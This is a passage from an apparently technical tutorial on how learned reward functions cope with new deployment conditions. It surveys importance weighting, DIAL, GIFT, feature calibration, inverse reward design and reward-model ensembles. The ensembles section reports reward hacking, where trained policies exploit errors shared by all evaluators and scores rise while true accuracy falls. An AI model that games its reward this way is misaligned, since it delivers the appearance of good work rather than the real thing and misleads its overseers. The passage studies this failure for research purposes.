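The correction requires every query to have some chance of being chosen. Most of the acquisition functions described earlier take the query with the highest score, which gives all the others a probability of zero. A developer can fix this by turning the scores into selection probabilities, or by choosing queries at random some of the time.

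Removing the bias does not always help. Weighting clearly helped when Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data, but it slightly harmed a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Flexible networks fit their training data too well, which makes their errors look smaller than they are. Active learning selects hard examples, which makes errors look larger, so the two biases partly cancel. The correction is therefore most useful for simple models with little overfitting, and for pools in which some kinds of query are rare. It is worth trying for a reward with four features and a real chance of misspecification, but it may have no effect on a large reward model or make it worse.

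A learner that keeps a probability distribution over rewards doesn't need the correction if its model is right. MacKay dismissed the problem in 1992 for this reason, but the model may be wrong.

Even a perfect correction only restores the proportions of the candidate set. If those differ from the proportions in the house, the developer also has to multiply each weight by the query's frequency in the house divided by its frequency in the candidate set. Farquhar and colleagues warn that when training data represent the test data poorly, the mismatch will tend to outweigh the bias from active selection. They do recommend the weights for evaluation, where overfitting is no longer a concern.

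### Why robots are harder than language models

A language model assigns a probability to every response it could write, so a developer with both the old and the new model can compute the exact ratio of the two models' probabilities for any response. Ackermann and colleagues did this for their whole dataset in about ten minutes. The developer can't compute the ratio if the comparisons came from an unknown model, as in some public datasets. The ratio also doesn't account for changes in the prompts.

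For a robot trajectory ξ, the ratio has more parts:

$$\frac{p_{\text{house}}(\xi)}{p_{\text{sim}}(\xi)} = \frac{p_{\text{house}}(s_0)}{p_{\text{sim}}(s_0)} \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{house}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{sim}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{house}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{p_{\text{sim}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

The developer may know both policies, but nobody knows the exact dynamics of the house. Small errors multiply across steps, so if the developer overestimates the dynamics ratio by 1% at each of each trip's 100 steps, the weight for a pair of trips is 7.3 times too high. In a deterministic simulator, the ratio may not exist. Each command leads to only one next state, so if the real arm ends up a millimetre away from it, the real trajectory has probability zero in the simulator.

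Comparing the distributions of a few features, such as speed and distance to the nearest person, is more practical, but it assumes that people's judgements depend only on those features. The developer can estimate the ratio of the two distributions directly, instead of estimating each one separately and dividing. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* explains that separate estimation tends to work poorly because estimating a distribution is itself hard. If the estimate of a simulator density is ten times too low, dividing by it makes the weight ten times too high. With only one feature, separate estimation can still work. In Sugiyama and colleagues' curve-fitting test, using it with the training inputs and 100 unlabelled target points made the error only slightly worse.

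No estimation method helps if the feature distributions don't overlap. In the speed-and-tilt example, every moving trip in the simulator has a tilted cup and every trip in the house has a level one. The correct weight for every comparison of moving trips in the simulator is therefore zero, and the developer has to collect new answers.

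## What can be done when deployment brings features the reward has not seen?

Importance weighting can't help with features that no answer covers. Suppose people compared trips past a laptop in the simulator, and the coffee robot then moves to a house with a tablet on the sofa and a cat on the rug. The reward function still scores a trip over the tablet, but nothing in the answers ensures that the score is right.

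Researchers have tried training the reward on features that look the same in training and deployment, translating new objects into familiar ones, asking people about the new features, and keeping many possible rewards and acting cautiously.

### Features that look the same in both settings

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, describe a method called DIAL for language models. It needs labelled comparisons from a source domain, such as English, and unlabelled text from a target domain, such as Korean. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Two small networks use the embedding. One outputs the reward, and the other, the critic, tries to give source texts higher scores than target texts. With z⁺ and z⁻ as the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

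$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\log \sigma\big(r(z^+) - r(z^-)\big)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \max_{d}\Big(\mathbb{E}_S[d(z)] - \mathbb{E}_T[d(z)]\Big).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the source comparisons. The second is the largest gap between the two domains' average scores under any critic d whose score changes no faster than the embedding does. This gap equals the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the source embeddings would have to move to match the target ones. The critic trains to widen the gap while the language model trains to close it. Once the gap is zero, the domains can't be told apart by their embeddings, and the hope is that whatever separates good from bad answers in English also does so in Korean.

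Wu and Choudhury tested four kinds of transfer with a small open model, Gemma-2b. The first three rows show accuracy on pairs, and the last shows a rank correlation with human scores.

| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal rewrites to the original Reddit posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
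| Ten safety comparisons to the full dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Fragments of student essays to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In the first row, DIAL did as well as training on target labels. The Korean, Thai and Chinese texts were machine translations that kept the original human votes, so people's judgements could not differ between the domains. On essays, DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap, and a simpler method that also trains the model to write the preferred responses did slightly better on this measure. Judging a whole essay probably involves qualities that no fragment has, such as how the argument fits together.

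A theorem in the same paper bounds the error on the target domain:

$$\epsilon_T \;\le\; \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T)$$

Here ε is the average probability that the reward gives to the wrong answer, K limits how fast the reward can change, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the texts of the two domains, which training can't change. Training only shrinks the distance between their embeddings, and the guarantee carries over to embeddings only if responses with the same embedding are equally good.

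Alignment can break that condition. Suppose 50% of trips in the simulator pass close to a person, but 90% of trips in the house do. To match the two distributions and still separate close trips from clear ones in the simulator, the network would have to embed 44% of the close trips in the house as if they were clear. The reward would then score those trips as safe.

Alignment can also erase a difference that matters. If simulated cups hold cold water and every cup in the house holds hot coffee, temperature perfectly distinguishes the simulation from the house, so the network learns to ignore it. People mind a cup passing close to them more when it holds hot coffee, but the reward can't reflect this.

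Wu and Choudhury give a similar example. The model has to find the one vegetable in a list of fruit in the source task, and the one fruit in a list of vegetables in the target task. The network can make fruit and vegetables look alike across the domains while the reward learns "not fruit". This rule is always right in the source task but always wrong in the target task. They recommend more varied target data, which makes this shortcut harder to use.

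### Translating new objects into familiar ones

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the learned reward as it is and use a language model, GPT-4o, to describe the new scene in terms of the old one. Their method has four steps:

1. **Infer the intent.** The language model compares a person's demonstrations with trajectories from an ordinary planner in the same scenes. Both are in text form, with readings such as the distance from cup to laptop at each moment. The model then names a goal that explains the difference, such as keeping liquids away from electronics.
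2. **Judge similarity.** A function K(s, s′ | ω) between 0 and 1 measures how interchangeable two states are for someone with intent ω. In practice, the language model only makes a yes-or-no judgement about each object.
3. **Map the new state.** The method replaces a new state s′ with the most similar training state, f(s′) = argmaxₛ K(s, s′ | ω). The tablet becomes a laptop, and an object with no bearing on the intent becomes a "distractor". The robot's own position stays the same.
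4. **Score the result.** The reward of a new trajectory ξ′ is R(f(ξ′)), the old reward of the translated trajectory.

The person's intent determines which similarities between objects matter. For example, someone might show a robot how to pack a paintbrush. A toothbrush has a similar name, and a broomstick has a similar shape. Modelling clay has neither, but it belongs in the bag if the person intends to pack art supplies, and not if they intend to set aside things for painting.

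Amin and colleagues tested GIFT with a simulated arm on four tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. They used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. They measured how often the reward picked the preferred trajectory from a pair, using 250 pairs per scene. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks, and by about 7% on the other two. The alternatives matched objects by their images, by their descriptions, or by asking the same language model without telling it the intent. That last version, which relied on common sense alone, treated many relevant objects as irrelevant.

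In small physical tests on two of the tasks, the reward ranked sets of four trajectories for a real Franka arm, each involving a different unfamiliar object. GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone. The demonstrations also came from the real arm, so the tests measured transfer to new objects, not transfer from a simulator to the real world.

Amin and colleagues also give a bound on the error that translation introduces. If the reward changes by at most L for each unit of dissimilarity 1 − K, then

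$$\big|\,R(f(\xi')) - R(\xi')\,\big| \;\le\; L \sum_t \Big(1 - K\big(f(s'_t),\, s'_t \mid \omega\big)\Big).$$

This bound is of limited use because it compares the translated score with R(ξ′), the learned reward applied directly to the unfamiliar scene. That value may be arbitrary, which is the problem GIFT is meant to solve. A more useful bound would compare the translated score with the person's true reward, but this requires assuming that the true reward is also similar wherever K is high. With yes-or-no judgements, K is 1 for every match, so the bound is zero even when the language model has matched the wrong objects.

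The inferred intent can be too broad or too narrow. If it is to keep coffee away from electronics, the robot will protect the tablet but not an open sketchbook, which the owner may value more. A more capable language model would probably make fewer mistakes, but a few demonstrations can fit several intents however good the model is.

GIFT also has no way to abstain. Under its instructions, the language model must label an object a distractor if it can't find a strong match, so the cat on the rug could count as irrelevant just because the simulator contained nothing like it.

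### Asking people what matters

In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) had people decide which features a robot should ignore. In their example, a robot trained on ceramic mugs crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner demonstrates the task once. The software searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the owner did, such as making the mug ceramic, and shows the owner the result. If the owner says the material shouldn't matter, the software makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of other materials and retrains the policy on them.

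People need this help to diagnose failures. In a pilot with five participants, nobody did better than chance at identifying the cause of a failure from the robot's behaviour alone. In the main study, 20 people diagnosed 12 failures each, and seeing the altered scene made them significantly more accurate. When the change mattered for their assigned task, they recognised this 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, they would have told the robot to ignore something important.

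The method changes the policy directly, without a reward function. It needs a list of the features that might change and software that can edit them in an image. It can also only start after a failure, which is acceptable if the failure is a dropped mug but not if someone is burned.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, ask the person about features before the robot learns the reward. They assume that a new context changes how much a feature matters, while the person's underlying priorities stay the same. For example, someone who wants the robot to protect electronics doesn't care how close it comes to a laptop when the cup it is carrying is empty.

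The method replaces each feature φᵢ with a *calibrated feature* φ′ᵢ, a small neural network that takes both the original feature and the full state. To train the network, a person compares two states and says in which one the robot better respects that feature alone, or that the two are equal. The Bradley–Terry formula applies as before, with φ′ᵢ in place of the reward. Ordinary preference queries then determine the weights on the calibrated features.

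For example, suppose keeping away from the laptop has a weight of 3, and a close pass scores 0.2 on that feature. The original reward for a close pass is 0.6 whether the cup is full or empty. A calibrated feature could stay at 0.2 for a full cup but rise to 1 for an empty one, since an empty cup can't damage the laptop. A close pass with an empty cup then gets a reward of 3, so the robot has no reason to take a detour.

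In simulations with a robot arm, this made rewards up to 15% more accurate than the best alternative when only five to ten preference queries were available. It needed a tenth as many queries to reach the same accuracy. Those counts exclude the 100 or 300 queries first used to train the features, although the alternatives got the same number.

Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They rated the calibrated features as significantly closer to their preferences than the originals, even after 25 queries per feature. The ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 queries. On distance from a person, six participants wanted roughly the same thing and the other six described five different variations, so a language model guessing what most people want would have been wrong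 for many of them.

The main failure came from drawing the queried pairs of states at random. In the simulations, the learned features still responded to distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest active learning as a remedy. The method also needs named features to start from, so it can't learn that the cat matters if no feature measures the distance to it.

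### Keeping many rewards and planning for the worst

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a hand-written reward. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps where the only terrain is dirt and grass, but the robot then encounters lava. The reward assigns some value to lava, but the designer never saw how that value affects the robot's behavior.

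They therefore treat the written reward w̃ as evidence about the true reward w, on the assumption that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in training:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; P(w)\, \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}$$

P(w) is the belief before seeing the designer's choice. The vector φ̃ is the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ on the training maps, β measures how good the designer is, and Z(w) normalises over the rewards the designer could have written. No behaviour on those maps touches lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero and the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). The robot therefore stays as uncertain about the lava weight as it was at the start.

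The robot then samples weights from this belief and picks the trajectory that does best under the worst of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\, \min_{w}\; w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Choosing the worst-case reward weights separately at each step worked better than choosing one set for the whole trajectory, because a limited sample of weights may not contain a set that assigns low reward to every kind of terrain.

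On test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. In a harder version, closer to a learned reward, each square had 50 sensor readings and no label for lava, and the reward came from a regression on 1,000 examples of the known terrains. The cautious robot still largely avoided the lava. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because some lava then looked like the target. Sorting new terrain into known categories can therefore hide the novelty that should make a robot cautious.

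A cautious robot can miss good outcomes even when its belief includes the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. In the speed-and-tilt example, every pair of weights that sums to −2 fits the simulator's answers. The table scores the options in the house, where the cup is always level, under three of those pairs.

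| Option in the house | (1, −3), true | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trip | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Slow trip | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious robot stays where it is and doesn't deliver the coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve this problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develop that idea.

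Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a milder form of caution when two sources of evidence disagree. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. Bayes' rule would multiply the two probabilities, which gives poor results because every possible reward is very unlikely according to one source or the other. They instead spread the belief over a range of rewards. The robot may then take any useful action that keeps its options open, but it is penalized for actions that make some plausible reward harder to achieve later.

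In their toy kitchen, cake and toast both require dough, while pasta requires the flour itself. One source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. If the robot's belief covers only behaviour between what the two sources favour, it makes dough and then stops. But each source may have some weights wrong. A broader belief, which can take each weight from either source, includes the possibility that the person wants only pasta, so the robot leaves the flour alone. Broadening the belief protects against more kinds of error but limits what the robot can do. The kitchen is a small grid, and nobody has tested the method on a learned neural reward or a physical robot.

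### Ensembles that share a mistake

For large reward models, developers often replace the belief over rewards with an ensemble of separately trained models. They average the models' scores or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. A robot could also stop or ask for help whenever the disagreement passes a threshold.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three language tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times. On familiar summaries, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

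Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs gave better policies than ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and both beat single reward models. Neither kind of ensemble stopped policies from exploiting errors common to all its members. For example, summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

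More recent papers reach similar conclusions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives guarantees for ensembles of unbiased reward models, but warns that models fine-tuned from one base model may share flawed preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against several evaluators at first got better at school mathematics problems, but later its accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising.

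Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. If J members have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

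They also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If all five give a response a 4, its true quality may be 4, or it may be 1 with every member overrating it by 3. The scores and the disagreement are the same either way, so a robot that abstains when members disagree would carry on in both cases. Detecting a shared error requires an outside check, such as people's answers about deployment. Afrin and Shihab recommend two checks of different kinds, because noise in a single check can't be distinguished from an error that all members share.

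This happens easily. In the speed-and-tilt example, five linear rewards fitted with the same penalty on large weights would all have weights (−1, −1), so they would agree about every trip in the house and all be wrong.

Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement also misses errors that all the models in the ensemble share. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which this method did no better than random choice for language reward models.

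### What each response needs

| Response | What it needs | How it treats the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Align features (DIAL) | Unlabelled deployment data | Like whatever familiar thing its features resemble |
| Translate objects (GIFT) | A reliable language model and correct object labels | As irrelevant, if nothing matches |
| Ask people | Human time, and a feature that measures the distance to the cat | However the person says |
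| Plan for the worst | A belief that includes the true reward, and tolerance for delays | As something to avoid |

Whether to ignore or avoid an unfamiliar feature depends on which mistake does more harm. A robot carrying hot coffee saves time if it ignores a harmless new rug, but it may scald the cat if it ignores that too, so it should probably avoid unfamiliar things until someone tells it otherwise. A language model that mostly gets unfamiliar text right may not need that much caution, since people can discard a bad summary.

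A developer could also combine the responses. The language model could suggest that the tablet is like a laptop, the robot could keep its distance in the meantime, and the owner could confirm the match with one answer. Amin and colleagues propose asking the user when the inferred intent is uncertain, but have not tested this. All of these approaches still depend on the robot's sensors detecting the cat.
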